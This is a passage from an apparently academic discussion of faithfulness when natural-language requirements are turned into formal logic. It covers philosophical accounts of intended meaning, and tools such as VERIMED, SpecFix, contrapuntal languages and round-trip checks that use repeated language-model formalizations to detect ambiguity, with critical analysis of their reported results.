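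Alignment and the acceptable-outputs definition work best for a **missing assumption**, because both include a place for what the text leaves out. Suppose whoever wrote the brake requirement assumed, without saying so, that only the pilot may switch the autopilot back on. An annotator can add this to the assumptions, link it to an empty place in G(e → ¬a), and label the link unfaithful. Equivalence to the intended reading gives the same verdict, but the definition doesn't prompt anyone to look for the gap. Matching some reading and supervaluation both need a list of readings, and it is hard to know where to end the list here. The pilot, a timer, or a controller on the ground might re-engage the autopilot. Each possibility adds a proposition that the text never mentions, and every reading added to the "or" formula can only weaken what the text definitely requires.

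**Deliberate latitude** calls for the acceptable-outputs definition. Equivalence to the intended reading agrees with it if the author's intention covers all the options, not just the one they pictured. Supervaluation goes wrong if someone mistakes the options for competing readings. In the two-brake example, this mistake treats "the service brake is always ready", G s, and "the parking brake is always ready", G p, as two sharpenings of the requirement. Joining them with "and" gives G(s ∧ p), the same incorrect formula that the small language model kept producing. Joining them with "or" gives G s ∨ G p, which is still too strict. It rejects a vehicle that has only the service brake ready in the morning and only the parking brake ready in the afternoon, which the author's requirement, G(s ∨ p), allows.

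## Whether there is an intended meaning to be faithful to

Several of these definitions compare a formula with what the requirement's author had in mind, so they assume the author had something definite in mind. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives an example for testing this assumption: "given a list of integers, remove duplicates." For the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], a program that keeps one copy of each number returns [1, 2, 3, 4]. A program that drops every number occurring more than once returns [1, 3, 4].

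There are three views of what a formula for this request could be faithful to. According to the *lost-intention view*, the author wanted one of these results, but the sentence doesn't show which. A faithful formula then exists, and the difficulty is identifying it. According to the *set-of-readings view*, a formula can be faithful only to the text, and this text supports two readings. A formula can match one of them or neither, but no formula is the single faithful one.

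Suppose the author did want one copy of each number. Keeping the first 2 gives [1, 2, 3, 4], and keeping the last gives [1, 3, 2, 4]. The author may never have thought about which to keep, in which case, on the *decision view*, a formalizer who requires the first copy is making a decision that can be good or bad but not faithful or unfaithful.

### An intention that the text does not show

Lahiri holds a nearly pure form of the lost-intention view, arguing that only the user can tell whether a specification is correct because the intent exists only in the user's head. This fits the cases where engineers recovered a precise meaning by asking the right people, as they did for an engine controller.

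Lahiri also distinguishes autoformalization, which seeks full fidelity to a complete source text, from intent formalization, which starts from an inherently incomplete prompt. The output of intent formalization can range from a few tests for the points that a programmer or a language model would most likely misread to a full specification. The distinction is a good one, but formalizers often can't tell which task they have. For example, nothing in the brake requirement shows that it lacks a condition for switching the autopilot back on. Even the textbook theorem about isosceles triangles needed an assumption that its wording didn't include.

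A prompt may be incomplete because the user settled a matter but didn't write it down, or because the user hadn't settled it. In the second case, asking the user can't recover an earlier intention because there was none. The problem is worse when requirements have several authors. A committee can approve a sentence because each member reads it differently, and then the members share no single intended meaning.

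The philosopher W. V. O. Quine raised a more radical doubt in 1960. He imagined a linguist who has to translate an unknown language without an interpreter. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But wherever there is a rabbit there is also an undetached part of a rabbit, so pointing and asking won't distinguish those two translations. The linguist can adopt either one and adjust the translation of other words to compensate. Quine's thesis, the indeterminacy of translation, is that people could write rival translation manuals that all fit everything the speakers are disposed to say and yet conflict with one another.

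If Quine is right, perhaps no requirement has a determinate meaning. But his argument applies to "volume above 400 mL" as much as to "as soon as possible", so it can't explain why the formalizer needs to ask the author only about the second. Quine's rival translation manuals also agree with every answer that speakers would give, whereas two readings of a requirement differ on at least one behaviour. If the author rejects [1, 3, 4] as the output for [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], that rules out one of the readings. Two formalizations that match the author's verdict on every possible behaviour have the same denotation, and any remaining difference in meaning does not affect what the machine may do.

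A follower of Quine could answer that the formalizer also has to translate the author's "no". That is true, but the same doubt then applies to all conversation, and to clear requirements as much as underspecified ones. The more ordinary problem with requirements is that the author has no verdict on some behaviours.

### What the text supports on its own

Philosophers who formalize arguments often work on texts whose authors are dead, so they need a standard that doesn't depend on asking them. Georg Brun judges a formula by the inferences it supports, as do Jaroslav Peregrin and Vladimír Svoboda. *Holistic Inferential Criteria of Adequate Formalization* (Reinmuth, 2020) sets out two principles from Peregrin and Svoboda. Under *reliability*, whenever an argument containing the formula is valid in the logic, the corresponding argument in ordinary language must be intuitively correct. Under *ambitiousness*,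 a formula is better if it translates a larger number of intuitively correct arguments into valid ones.

Their standard example is an inference usually credited to the logician Augustus De Morgan: every horse is an animal, so every head of a horse is a head of an animal. The premise becomes ∀x(Hx → Jx), where ∀x means "for every x", H means "is a horse" and J means "is an animal". Here are three candidates for the conclusion, with ∃y for "there is a y" and Ixy for "x is a head of y":

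- C1: ∀x(Fx → Gx), where F means "is a head of a horse" and G means "is a head of an animal"
- C2: ∀x(∃y(Hy ∧ Ixy) → ∃y(Jy ∧ Ixy))
- C4: ∀x(Hx ∧ ∃y Iyx → Jx ∧ ∃y Iyx)

C1 doesn't follow from the premise, because nothing connects F and G with H and J. C2 does follow, so ambitiousness favours it. But C4, which in English is "every horse that has a head is an animal that has a head", follows too. C2 and C4 have different denotations, although they differ in truth value only if some horse is not an animal but shares its head with one. Few people have firm intuitions about such a case. Reinmuth reports that Brun has a further principle that rules out accepting both formulas, but it doesn't determine which one to reject.

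The same tests apply to requirements. Together with "the brake is on now", the same-state formula for the brake implies "the autopilot is off now". The formula is reliable only if the English requirement also supports this conclusion, and engineers may disagree about whether it does.

Someone who tests a formula in this way has to presume that the formalizations of other sentences are correct, and may later revise them. Brun calls this procedure bootstrapping. In *Criteria for logical formalization*, Peregrin and Svoboda present formalization as a search for reflective equilibrium, an idea they take from Nelson Goodman, in which the formalizer adjusts rules and particular judgements to each other until they agree. Brun (2014), in *Reconstructing Arguments*, adds that the tasks involved have partly conflicting goals and interact in feedback loops.

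Reinmuth mainly objects that the two principles can't distinguish between logically equivalent formulas. Logicians have reason to worry about this, because a formalizer could use one formula for two equivalent sentences and so "prove" their equivalence in a single trivial step. This matters less for requirements, since equivalent formulas allow the same behaviours.

He also discusses a difficulty that is more serious here, which is that some arguments are correct only because of what we know about their subject, such as what horses are. An engineer who knows that pilots always switch autopilots back on by hand may judge that "the autopilot stays off after the brake is released" follows from the brake requirement. That judgement depends on an assumption that isn't in the text, and a formalizer who trusts the judgement may credit the text with a condition it doesn't contain.

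*A Wide-Reflective-Equilibrium Conception of Reconstructive Formalization* (2014) deliberately includes such knowledge, requiring the formalizer to also fit the formula to background beliefs about the text's author, the author's thought and other relevant context. This is sensible, but it brings back the author, whom the set-of-readings view was meant to leave out.

Reflective equilibrium also does not guarantee a single result. Martin (2024) objects in *Reflective equilibrium in logic* that the method is itself underspecified when applied to logical theories. Two engineers who start from different judgements about the brake could each reach an equilibrium, one with the same-state formula and the other with the next-state formula. We could call both formulas admissible, but we could not call both correct for the same author.

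### A case that nobody considered

Friedrich Waismann's 1945 idea of open texture gives a reason to expect unconsidered cases almost everywhere. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) defines a word as having open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor the facts determine whether the word applies. In one of Waismann's examples, a creature next door looks and behaves like a cat, but later grows to a gigantic size or comes back from the dead. It is unsettled whether the creature is a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species, because nobody has needed a rule for such a case.

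Waismann separated open texture from vagueness. We can make "tall" less vague by agreeing on a height, but we can't close every gap in the meaning of "cat", because we can't foresee every doubtful case. Shapiro and Roberts also discuss the word "mother", an example from Simon Blackburn. People normally used the word on the assumption that one woman produces the egg and carries the child. When technology separated these roles, the old use of the word didn't settle which woman was the mother.

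The word "pilot" in the brake requirement could become unclear in the same way. If a later version of the vehicle let a controller on the ground engage the manual brake, it would be unclear whether that counted as the pilot engaging it. The formula G(e → ¬a) specifies exactly how e and a relate, but it contains no rule for deciding whether e is true in this situation. Formalization therefore leaves open texture in place wherever someone has to decide whether a proposition is true of the world.

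Shapiro and Roberts say that a community can decide such a case one way or the other, let the word acquire several senses, or coin new terms. These options all shape future usage without recovering what the word already meant.

Against Waismann, many philosophers hold that a word such as "gold" refers to whatever natural kind science finds the samples belong to, so a new case may have a right answer before anyone knows it. Shapiro and Roberts neither accept nor reject this, but they find open texture intuitively right for artefacts such as cars and chairs, and requirements are mostly about artefacts. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* raises a different objection, that Waismann doesn't satisfactorily distinguish semantic from epistemic points. We might be unsure what to call the giant cat even if there is a correct answer. A defender of the lost-intention view can likewise say that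 the author's intention may cover the case of the ground controller, though nobody has worked out how.

### Judging a decision

If formalizing a requirement sometimes means making a decision, we need a way to tell good decisions from bad ones. Rudolf Carnap's account of explication, from 1950, is the best-known model. An explication replaces an inexact concept with a more exact one for some purpose. Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, describes two steps. Someone first clarifies the old concept informally, choosing one sense if the word has several and giving clear cases on both sides, and then states rules for the new one. Carnap judged the result by four criteria, all of them matters of degree:

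- similarity: people can use the new concept in place of the old one where it matters;
- exactness: the new concept is more exact than the old one;
- fruitfulness: the new concept allows many general laws;
- simplicity: its rules, and the laws that use it, are simple, which serves to choose between concepts that do well on the other criteria.

For the aircraft that must start a heading adjustment "as soon as possible", a limit of 200 milliseconds could do well on all four criteria if it separates the clearly prompt responses from the clearly slow ones and supports useful proofs. A limit of 210 might do just as well. Carnap would accept this, because he thought an inexact concept has no single correct replacement. *Quine on Explication* (Raab, 2021) points out that Carnap didn't require the replacement to come as close as possible to the original meaning, and that Quine agreed with him. Someone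 who doubts that meanings are determinate can still accept explication, because the replacement doesn't have to mean the same thing as the original.

But explication gives a formalizer too much freedom. In one of Carnap's examples, biologists replaced the everyday concept *fish* with *piscis*, which excludes whales. They could do this because they were building their own theory, but a formalizer who reclassifies a clear case changes somebody else's requirement. The similarity criterion should therefore be strict for clear cases and allow freedom only for the rest. Brun's account allows this, because he treats explication as one of several kinds of conceptual re-engineering that share a structure but have different aims and criteria. For requirements, "fruitful" could mean that engineers can test the formula and that a machine can satisfy it.

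The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* adds that a concept needs explication only if it isn't exact enough for the purpose in question. If a planned proof concerns only the final angle of the aircraft, the formalizer doesn't need to make "as soon as possible" exact yet.

### Ground models

Engineers face a version of this problem too. Egon Börger and others developed the abstract state machine method, in which engineers write a first precise model of the system, called the ground model, and then refine it into code in rigorous steps that preserve correctness. Engineers can prove the later steps correct, but not the step from the customer's words to the ground model. Fantechi, Gnesi and Semini, in *Language and communication problems in formalization*, quote Börger's remark that "there are no mathematical means to prove the correctness" of that step. He treats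 it as a communication problem, in which the customer and the designer have to reach a common understanding of what to build and record it in a contract with a model that both can inspect.

This fits all three views. Inspection may bring out an intention that the customer already had, or the two sides may create their common understanding while they talk.

Fantechi and colleagues used a tool to check 39 sentences describing a steam boiler for suspicious wording. It flagged ten for their wording about time, and the researchers judged nine of these ambiguous. One sentence has the program return to its normal or degraded mode "as soon as" a measuring unit is repaired. The researchers give one formula that requires the return in the next step and another that requires it eventually, and the analyst has to choose between them. The "or" in the same sentence may be deliberate latitude, in which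 case the formula can keep it.

Another sentence mentions a "satisfactory" water level. For illustration, the researchers assume that this means any level from N1 to N2 inclusive, two limits named elsewhere in the description. The rest of the text supports this choice. It says the program may adjust the level when it is below N1 or above N2, which suggests that a level of exactly N1 needs no correction. However, the text requires the program only to *try* to maintain a satisfactory level in rescue mode, while their formula makes the level satisfactory whenever the program is in that mode. A customer could notice this discrepancy by inspecting the model, but no proof that starts from the model will reveal it.

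### Settled and unsettled behaviours

We don't have to choose one view for a whole requirement. At the time of writing, the author's intention may settle some behaviours and not others. Let A be the behaviours that it allows, F the behaviours that it forbids, and U the behaviours that it leaves unsettled. A formula ψ is then faithful if

A ⊆ ⟦ψ⟧ and F ∩ ⟦ψ⟧ = ∅

where ∅ is the empty set. In other words, the formula allows everything in A and nothing in F. Its treatment of U is a decision. If U is empty, the definition reduces to equivalence to the intended reading. If U contains n behaviours, up to 2ⁿ different denotations are equally faithful.

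The number can be lower because the author may have views about combinations of results. Suppose someone writes "remove duplicates", wanting one copy of each number, and has never considered which copy to keep. For [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], the result [1, 3, 4] belongs to F, while [1, 2, 3, 4] and [1, 3, 2, 4] both belong to U. Those two results can be allowed or forbidden in four ways, but forbidding both would leave the program with no acceptable answer, which the author surely didn't want. Three options remain: keep the first copy, keep the last, or allow either. If the author had thought about the order and didn't care, both results would be in A, and only the option that allows either would be faithful.

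If nobody can reach the author, the formalizer can use supervaluation to fill A and F. U then grows to include the behaviours on which the readings disagree.

### Recognition or a new preference

The decision view is interesting only if U is often large, and there is good reason to doubt that it is, because authors often recognize the right answer to a case they have never mentioned as soon as they see it. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a tool that shows users test cases on which candidate programs disagree and lets them answer "yes", "no" or "undef". In his example, a user who asks for the shared elements of two lists accepts [2, 3] for [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], but rejects [2, 2] for [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3].

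The request didn't mention repeated elements, but the natural explanation is that the user wanted a set all along. Intentions are general, so someone who asks for even numbers means to include 7,316 even if they never thought of that number.

But the user may have formed the preference on seeing [2, 2]. A preference formed in half a second could feel just like recognizing one they already had. Wagner and colleagues described users who discover what they want only after seeing a result. Quine had a similar worry about his linguist, who has to propose sentences to the speaker to learn anything but may slant the answers by doing so.

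Asking the same author again a few weeks later can help separate the two explanations. A changed answer is good evidence that nothing was settled, unless the author was careless or has since learned something. An unchanged answer is weaker evidence of a settled intention than it looks. If an author has no settled intention and independently answers "allow" with probability p each time, the two answers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 50% when p is 0.5 and 82% when p is 0.9. Agreement would be even more likely if the author remembered the first answer.

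A better experiment would first show half of the authors [2, 2] as the proposed result and the other half [2]. An intention that existed before the question can't depend on which result the author saw first. If 80% of one group wanted a set and only 55% of the other did, then, chance differences aside, the result shown first would have affected the answers of at least 25% of the authors.

Asking several stakeholders separately tests whether they share an intention. If they agree about a case that the text omits, they may share an assumption that nobody wrote down, or they may only share a habit from the same programming language. If they disagree, they have no single intention in common, although each of them could still have a definite one.

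Existing measurements address this question only indirectly. In a controlled study of 15 professional developers, which Lahiri summarizes, TiCoder raised the share of correct judgements about AI-generated code from 40% to 84%. This is good evidence that concrete cases help people evaluate programs. But the tasks came from benchmarks, where the right answers were fixed in advance, so the result can't show whether people with their own requirements find their answers or invent them. The survey by Fischbach and colleagues is closer to the test with several stakeholders. Its practitioners split almost evenly over what happens when the condition in a requirement does not occur. However, they were interpreting sentences supplied by researchers, so the survey shows that readers disagree but doesn't show that the writers of requirements lack an intended meaning.

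The answer matters when someone has to judge earlier work. An author usually has the right to decide a case on the spot, and from then on the formula has to match that decision. But if the author's preference for a set is new, a formula written last week that allowed [2, 2] was not unfaithful at the time.

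## Disagreement between repeated formalizations as a sign of ambiguity

A language model can formalize the same requirement many times without its earlier answers affecting the later ones, as long as each request starts a new session, whereas a human author asked twice may remember the first answer. If the resulting formulas differ in meaning, the text may have more than one reading. Hall and Eiers used this idea in VERIMED, a tool that checks medical device requirements, and tried it on 64 safety requirements for a hemodialysis machine, which cleans a patient's blood outside the body.

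The method is attractive because it needs neither a reference formula nor an expert. But a model can produce different formulas for a clear requirement because it makes mistakes, and matching formulas for an ambiguous one because it chooses the same interpretation every time.

### How VERIMED compares formalizations

VERIMED starts from a fixed vocabulary of 85 variables, such as flow rates and alarm states. It also has a set of domain constraints, C, which record background facts, for example that a flow rate is never negative. It then handles each requirement separately:

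1. The language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, receives the vocabulary and the requirement and writes a formula. It does this five times in independent calls, at a temperature (a setting for randomness) high enough to make its output vary.
2. For each pair of formulas, ρ₁ and ρ₂, an SMT solver looks for a distinguishing behaviour that respects the constraints, which means an assignment that satisfies C ∧ ρ₁ ∧ ¬ρ₂ or C ∧ ρ₂ ∧ ¬ρ₁.
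3. If there is none, the two formulas count as the same encoding.
4. If the five formulas contain more than one encoding, VERIMED flags the requirement as "ambiguity-sensitive".

The constraints in C prevent some pointless flags. Suppose one formula sets a limit for flows from 0 to 200 mL/min and another sets it for any flow up to 200. They differ only for negative flows, which C rules out, so they count as the same encoding. Without C, the solver could return a flow of −5 mL/min, and an engineer would have to consider a state that can't occur.

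VERIMED flagged 12 of the 64 requirements, or 18.8%. Two of them set the volume of air that the machine tolerates in the blood line. The limit is 0.2 mL if the flow is "in the range of 0 to 200 mL/min" and 0.3 mL if it is in the range of 200 to 400. The model's formulas disagreed at exactly 200, which exposed a real defect in the text that a human reader could easily miss. If both ranges include 200, the limit there must be 0.2 and 0.3 at once, so the two rules together forbid a flow of exactly 200. If both exclude it, the machine has no limit at that flow.

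### The reported counts

Hall and Eiers report a mean of 1.59 distinct encodings per requirement, or 102 in total. The 52 unflagged requirements have one each, which leaves 50 for the 12 flagged ones, or about four each. Four distinct encodings in five samples would suggest a formalizer that rarely repeats an answer more than a text with two clear readings.

The average is misleading, though. Five of the flagged requirements had two encodings each, two had three, two had four, two had six and one had 14. These counts add up to 50, but the last three are impossible because five samples can contain at most five different encodings. Those three counts make up more than half of the total.

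The reported figure for pairwise agreement before any rewriting, 44.0% of the pairs of formulas, has a similar problem. Five samples per requirement make 10 pairs, so the 64 requirements have 640 pairs. The 52 requirements in full agreement account for 520 of them, so the figure should be at least 81%. The reported confidence interval, 41.7% to 46.3%, is also too narrow for 640 pairs and would fit about 1,800 pairs.

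Perhaps the 44.0% covers only the flagged requirements, with more samples for each. Twelve requirements with 18 samples each would give 1,836 pairs, and 18 samples could contain 14 encodings. But Hall and Eiers don't mention extra samples, and they attribute the counts to five formalizations per requirement. The count of 12 flagged requirements doesn't depend on any of this, so it is the safer figure.

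### What the formulas disagreed about

The flagged requirements have different kinds of defects. The air limits and a temperature range are each ambiguous at an endpoint. Two others, which had six encodings each, require the machine to enter bypass mode when the conductivity or temperature of the dialysis fluid goes "beyond permissible limits". Other requirements in the same document give those limits, but the model received only one requirement at a time, so some of the disagreement may come from missing context.

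Another flagged requirement is that the software "put the machine in bypass and execute an alarm signal". The rewritten version that ended the disagreement uses "activate bypass mode" instead and changes little else. The test questions that Hall and Eiers wrote for the machine mention a bypass mode, a bypass valve and disconnecting the dialyzer from the fluid, so the model was probably choosing between related variables that an engineer might regard as parts of one event.

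A fourth example is the requirement that "once empty dialyzer has been confirmed", the blood pump "cannot be started anymore". Starting is an event, but VERIMED's formulas describe only the machine's current state. So the model had to express the rule in terms of states, much as the formulas for the brake requirement replaced "engages" with "is on".

Each of these flags points to something an engineer might want to look at, but they are weaker evidence of how often the method detects ambiguity specifically. Hall and Eiers report no independent judgement of which of the 64 requirements are ambiguous, so we don't know how many flags were false alarms or how many ambiguous requirements VERIMED missed.

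### Rewriting the text until the samples agree

When VERIMED flags a requirement, it prompts the model to rewrite the text minimally, giving it the distinguishing behaviours and one formula for each encoding. VERIMED then formalizes the new text five times and repeats the process if the formulas still differ. Over five rounds, flagged requirements fell from 12 to 0, and all 320 formulas for the final texts were valid. The user then reviews the result.

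This gives the text a single reading, at least for this model, but it doesn't show that the author meant that reading. The loop stops at any text the model formalizes consistently. For the air limits, the rewrite puts a flow of exactly 200 in the lower range, so the stricter limit of 0.2 mL applies. That seems sensible for a safety rule, but a rewrite that put 200 in the upper range would also have scored perfectly.

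Some rewrites change more than an endpoint. The requirement with 14 encodings originally had a pump deliver anticoagulant "at the set rate or set volume", but the rewrite requires "exactly the set rate" and drops the volume. If the author meant to allow either, a pump that delivers the set volume at a different rate would now violate the requirement. Another rewrite turned a rule that the blood pump cannot be started into a rule that it cannot be "started or kept running", which adds a duty to stop a pump that is already on. Both changes may be good, but the model made them without evidence of what the author wanted.

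Jia, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements*, provide some evidence of how little agreement achieves by itself. Their tool, SpecFix, has a model write 20 programs for a task and groups the programs by behaviour. It measures their disagreement by semantic entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of programs in group i. H is 0 if all the programs behave alike. SpecFix rewrites the task to lower H, but it also tries to make the programs match any examples of inputs and outputs in the original description. Those examples are evidence of what the author wanted, and the author supplied them before the model chose a reading.

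In one experiment with GPT-4o, rewriting only to lower the entropy raised the share of programs that passed the hidden tests by 0.9%, rewriting only to match the examples raised it by 4.2%, and doing both raised it by 6.8%. These are relative gains on one benchmark with an older model, and they concern programs rather than formalizations. They still support the objection to VERIMED's loop, because most of the gain came from matching the examples.

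### Different formulas for a clear text

Dai and colleagues show that formalizations of a text can differ even when it has only one plausible reading. The language model Qwen3.6-Flash formalized task 135 of HumanEval, the one about finding the last drop in a list, 30 times. Its most common answer, given eight times, was the unsound formula that always allows −1. The correct formula appeared five times. No competent reader would take the sentence to permit −1 for every list, yet VERIMED's rule would flag it as ambiguity-sensitive. Choosing the most common formula would be worse, because it would select the unsound one.

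Measured disagreement also increases with the number of samples. Across 161 tasks in HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, Dai and colleagues found a mean semantic entropy of 1.44 bits with five samples, 2.84 with 30 and 3.17 with 50. An entropy of 1.44 bits corresponds to 2.7 equally common encodings, and 3.17 bits to nine. A typical short programming task is unlikely to have nine readings, so much of this variety must be error, especially as the model's initial formulas included a correct one for only 39% of the tasks.

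VERIMED's rate of 12 flags in 64 looks low by comparison. A fixed vocabulary gives the model fewer ways to express a requirement, and most of the dialysis requirements are simple conditions without the loops and lists that make programming tasks hard to formalize. The rate of false alarms will therefore vary with the model, the vocabulary and the difficulty of the logic, so engineers can't reuse one project's threshold in another.

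### The same formula for an unclear text

Repeated sampling can also miss an ambiguity because the model produces the same reading every time. One task description studied by Jia and colleagues asks for a program that deletes "repeating" connections from a graph. This could mean deleting every connection that occurs more than once, or keeping the first copy and deleting the rest. The language model DeepSeek-V3 wrote 20 programs, and all 20 kept the first copy. An example in the description showed that the author wanted every copy deleted, so all 20 programs were wrong.

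Sometimes the other reading does appear, but rarely. In another of their tasks, the reading that fits the author's example accounted for only 10% of the samples. Suppose a model produces just two encodings of a requirement, and the less common one has probability q. The probability that n independent samples all agree is

(1 − q)ⁿ + qⁿ

For q = 0.1 and five samples this is 59%, so VERIMED would more often than not report such a requirement as stable. With 30 samples it falls to 4%. Some of the 52 unflagged dialysis requirements may therefore have a second reading that five samples missed. Taking more samples would reveal more of these readings, but it would also pick up more of the model's rare mistakes.

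Using several different models instead of one still produces correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares answers to benchmark questions and finds that two models often give the same wrong answer, particularly if both are accurate. One model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although they have no publicly known connection.

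*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions.

These percentages probably overstate the problem for formalization, because a formula can be wrong in far more ways than an answer chosen from a short list. But an ambiguous sentence has only a few readings. If most models learned from similar text to prefer the same one, they will agree on it regardless of what the author meant.

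### Contrapuntal languages

Dai and colleagues try to prevent this kind of agreement by changing the language in which the model writes its formulas. For each task, they construct two artificial languages, which they call "contrapuntal", and accept a formula only if the model produces an equivalent one in the other language.

The construction starts with ten ordinary formulas from the model, called seeds. A program cuts each seed into fragments, and each fragment becomes a building block of the new language, with holes where other blocks fit. Cutting the seeds in two different ways gives two languages. Take the seed p → q:

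- One language might have the blocks "p → □" and "q", where □ is a hole. The seed then consists of two blocks, one inside the other.
- The other might have the blocks "□ → □", "p" and "q". The seed then consists of three blocks.

An SMT solver helps choose the cuts so that each language can express every seed, and so that renaming the blocks never turns a formula for a seed in one language into a formula for that seed in the other. The model then writes ten formulas in each language, a program expands them into ordinary logic, and the solver looks for equivalent pairs across the two languages. Because the model has to build the formula differently in each language, Dai and colleagues expect it to repeat fewer of its mistakes.

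Using two languages moderately reduces repeated mistakes. On HumanEval+, 25.2% of pairs of wrong formulas in ordinary logic contained the same mistake, compared with 21.9% of pairs with one wrong formula from each language. On LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of harder problems from programming competitions, the share fell from 10.1% to 5.7%.

The benefit was larger for the accepted formulas. The table gives averages over three settings: GPT-5.4 mini, and Qwen3.6-Flash with and without extended reasoning. "Correct" means a formula passed all the tests for soundness and completeness.

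| Method | HumanEval+: tasks with an accepted formula | HumanEval+: accepted formulas that were correct | LiveCodeBench: tasks with an accepted formula | LiveCodeBench: accepted formulas that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| most common formula | 73% | 52% | 49% | 43% |
| round-trip check | 65% | 49% | 52% | 28% |
| contrapuntal languages | 30% | 60% | 9% | 57% |

The new method accepts far fewer formulas, but those it accepts are more reliable. The lower acceptance rate is mostly justified, since the seeds included a correct formula for only 39% of the HumanEval+ tasks and 13% of the LiveCodeBench tasks. How the languages differ also matters. When Dai and colleagues instead split the seeds at random and built one language from each half, the share of correct formulas fell by a relative 15%.

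Still, about two in five accepted formulas did not pass every test, some because the solver ran out of time. Agreement between the two languages is better evidence than agreement within one, but it can still miss many errors. One reason is that both languages are built from fragments of the seeds, so a misreading shared by all the seeds can survive in both.

### Two languages, two answers

Dai and colleagues also describe how the two languages led to different readings of HumanEval task 154, which is about rotated words and doesn't specify what should happen when the second word is empty. They report that it was one of 20 tasks that every model tested identified as ambiguous in an analysis with SpecFix.

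In ordinary logic, 22 of Qwen3.6-Flash's 30 formulas were valid. Of these, 13 required the answer True for "abc" and the empty word, two required False, and the other seven each differed from all the rest. Eight of the ten formulas in one of the contrapuntal languages required False, while all ten in the other required True.

Someone who sampled only in the second language would see perfect agreement and conclude that the text was clear. The samples probably agree because the building blocks make one reading easier to write than the other. VERIMED's fixed vocabulary could have the same effect. The samples will agree on any question that the choice of variables has already settled, as the choice of e did for the brake.

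This is a single example, which Dai and colleagues noticed while looking through their results by hand. The ordinary formulas also disagreed, so it doesn't show that ordinary sampling misses the ambiguity. But those formulas fell into nine groups, and an engineer would have had to look through all of them to see that the empty word mattered. Comparing the most common formula in each language showed this directly.

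The acceptance rule can hide such a conflict because it needs only one equivalent pair. If either of the two remaining formulas in the first language had required True and otherwise matched the ten in the second, the method would have accepted the True reading. Looking for ambiguity requires comparing the most common formulas in each language, as Dai and colleagues did here, rather than only checking whether any pair matches.

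### The round-trip check

Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, check a formula by translating it back into English. A language model formalizes a text x as a formula y₁, describes y₁ in a new English text x′, and formalizes x′ as y₂. Each step is a separate call, and the model that writes y₂ never sees x. If a solver proves that y₁ and y₂ are equivalent, the formula passes. If not, a language model judges which step first lost meaning, and the system repairs that step and redoes the later ones, for up to three rounds.

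They tried this on traffic and wildlife rules from Texas law.

| Rules | Model | Passed at first | Passed after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 traffic rules | Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% | 85.3% |
| 150 traffic rules | GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 82.7% |
| 77 wildlife rules | Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3% | 85.7% |
| 76 wildlife rules | GPT-5.2 | 67.1% | 78.9% |

To test whether passing is related to fidelity, they used a small language model to compare x with x′ and counted a rule as drifting if the two texts seemed unrelated or contradictory. A pass is some evidence of fidelity, since 16.2% of passing rules drifted, compared with 28.7% of failing ones, pooled over all their repair methods.

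But the repairs raised the pass rate much more than they reduced drift. Across the table's four rows, passes rose from 258 of 453 to 378, while drifting rules fell only from 86 to 80. The small model is a crude judge of legal English, as Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge, so it may have missed some improvements. Even so, the comparison suggests that many repairs made the two formulas agree without bringing the English description closer to the original rule.

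One of the researchers also judged 25 formulas without knowing which had passed the check. Thirteen of the 14 that passed were faithful, but so were eight of the 11 that failed. If passing were unrelated to fidelity, a split at least this favourable to the check would occur about 21% of the time. The sample is therefore too small to settle much, but it suggests that most failures are false alarms.

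More fundamentally, the round-trip check can miss ambiguity because the first translation chooses a reading, and the English description then spells out that choice. Suppose a model formalizes the brake requirement with the same-state formula, G(e → ¬a). A good description of this formula would be "whenever the brake is on, the autopilot is off", and formalizing that sentence gives the same formula again. The next-state formula would also pass, with the description "whenever the brake is on, the autopilot is off one step later", even though the two formulas conflict.

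Amrollahi and colleagues give a similar warning about errors. If the first translation drops a condition, the description will lack it too, and the second formula will match the first. The check does catch inconsistency between translations. Hall and Eiers applied it to 144 requirements for a pump that delivers pain relief on a patient's demand. On the first attempt, 135 passed, and the other nine passed after one repair. The failures typically came from translation errors, such as a missing "else" branch or a wrongly assigned alarm setting, rather than from defects in the requirements.

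All 64 dialysis requirements also passed a round trip. Hall and Eiers don't specify whether they used the original texts or the rewritten ones. They describe VERIMED as formalizing only requirements that have passed the ambiguity test, which suggests they used the rewritten texts. But when they discuss the results of this experiment, they quote one of the flagged requirements, the bypass rule for conductivity, in its original wording.

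If the round trip used the original texts, it passed 12 requirements that the same model formalizes in at least two incompatible ways. If it used the rewritten texts, the model had already removed the disagreement before the check began. Either way, the 64 passes do not show that the original requirements had only one reading.

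## What engineers found when they formalized requirements

When several formalizations of a requirement disagree, someone still has to find out whether the text is defective or the formalizer made a mistake. Engineers who formalize by hand can ask the people who wrote the requirement. Their reports, mostly from aerospace, are the main evidence that formalization exposes defects in requirements.

### Spacecraft fault protection

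*Experiences Using Formal Methods for Requirements Modeling*, by Easterbrook, Lutz and colleagues, describes three NASA studies from before the launch of the Cassini probe to Saturn. All three concern fault protection, the software that detects a failed component and then switches to a backup or puts the spacecraft into a safe state. In each study, one or two outside experts in formal methods worked part-time on requirements that were still changing.

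| Study | Requirements | Effort | Reported issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Station, general fault handling | 18 pages | 2 person-months | 15, of which 3 major |
| Space Station, communications bus | 15 pages | 1.5 person-months | 4 major, plus minor ones about terminology |
| Cassini | 85 pages | 12 person-months | 37 |

One requirement in the bus study is a single long sentence specifying when the software must treat every device on the bus, a shared communications line, as failed. The experts asked four people to restate this ambiguous sentence as a truth table, and all four tables had different meanings.

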